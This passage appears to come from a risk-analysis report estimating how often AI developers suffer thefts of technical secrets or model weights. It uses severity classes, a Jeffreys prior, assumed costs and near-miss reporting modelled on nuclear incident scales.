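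The tail for personal data may come largely from differences in the size of organisations. Maillart and Sornette note that the share of organisations above size S is roughly proportional to 1/S, and they found that the largest breaches grow with the number of employees to the power 1.3. A breach of V records therefore requires an organisation whose size is at least roughly proportional to V^(1/1.3). The share of organisations that large is proportional to V^(−1/1.3), which gives a tail index of 0.77, close to the 0.7 they measured. Five developers of the most capable models vary less in size than all the organisations in a breach database, so size differences probably contribute less to the tail of their losses.

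A thief can take a thousand customer records or ten million, but part of a model's weights may be worth very little without the rest. The loss from a complete theft depends on how far the model is ahead of its rivals, who has it and what they do with it, and a count of stolen records doesn't measure any of these.

An estimate of the losses from a compromise could be too high or too low. Meta and Mistral stayed in business after their weights leaked, so a leak need not ruin a developer. But Meta had already been sharing its model with researchers, and Mistral's was an older model. A state that secretly copied a developer's best unreleased model could do much more damage, and there is no known case from which to estimate that damage.

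### Rates by severity class

An analyst can summarise the risk by multiplying the frequency of compromises by their mean loss. This works for the French complaints, which include thousands of losses and no single one that dominates the total, but for AI developers it can leave out the most important loss.

If we assume for illustration that each theft of technical secrets costs $10 million, the crude rate of 0.10 confirmed thefts per firm-year gives an expected loss of $1 million a year for each developer. This estimate excludes losses from stolen weights, because no theft of weights is known.

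The alternative is to estimate a separate rate for each severity class, defined here by what the intruder took. The table uses Jeffreys' prior, which adds half an event to each count, and an assumed cost of $1 billion for a theft of weights.

| Severity class | Known cases | Estimated rate per firm-year | One firm, one year | Assumed cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secrets, but not weights | 2 | 0.125 | 11% | $10 million | $1.25 million |
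| Weights, taken by a state | 0 | 0.025 | 2.4% | $1 billion | $25 million |

The expected loss is now about $26 million a year, and 95% of it comes from a class with no known cases. This total is no more reliable than the assumed costs, but because the classes are separate, readers can substitute their own costs without changing the probabilities. A government that valued the loss of a technological lead at $100 billion would calculate an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year from the second row.

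Severity classes spread a small record even more thinly. If the analyst divided thefts of weights by type of model and gave each type its own prior, the combined rate would rise with no new evidence, as it did with RAND's nine categories of attack. It is better to estimate the rate for all thefts of weights first and then divide it among the classes. Losses will also vary within a class, so each class needs a range of costs.

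Wheatley and colleagues suggest a severity scale for cyber incidents, similar to the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades nuclear incidents and accidents on eight levels. A simple scale would let companies report quickly without revealing confidential details. They also want companies to report near misses. Counting only disasters would miss the lessons of near misses like the one at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant. When the 2011 tsunami hit Japan, Daini kept one external power line and avoided a complete blackout, unlike its neighbour Fukushima Daiichi.

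For an AI developer, a near miss might be staff stopping an intruder on a system that held model weights. If the five developers had recorded four such near misses in 20 firm-years, and investigators judged that one in ten would normally end in a theft, the implied rate would be 0.02 thefts per firm-year. The one-in-ten figure would still be a judgement, but investigators could base it on what intruders had done inside AI developers' systems.
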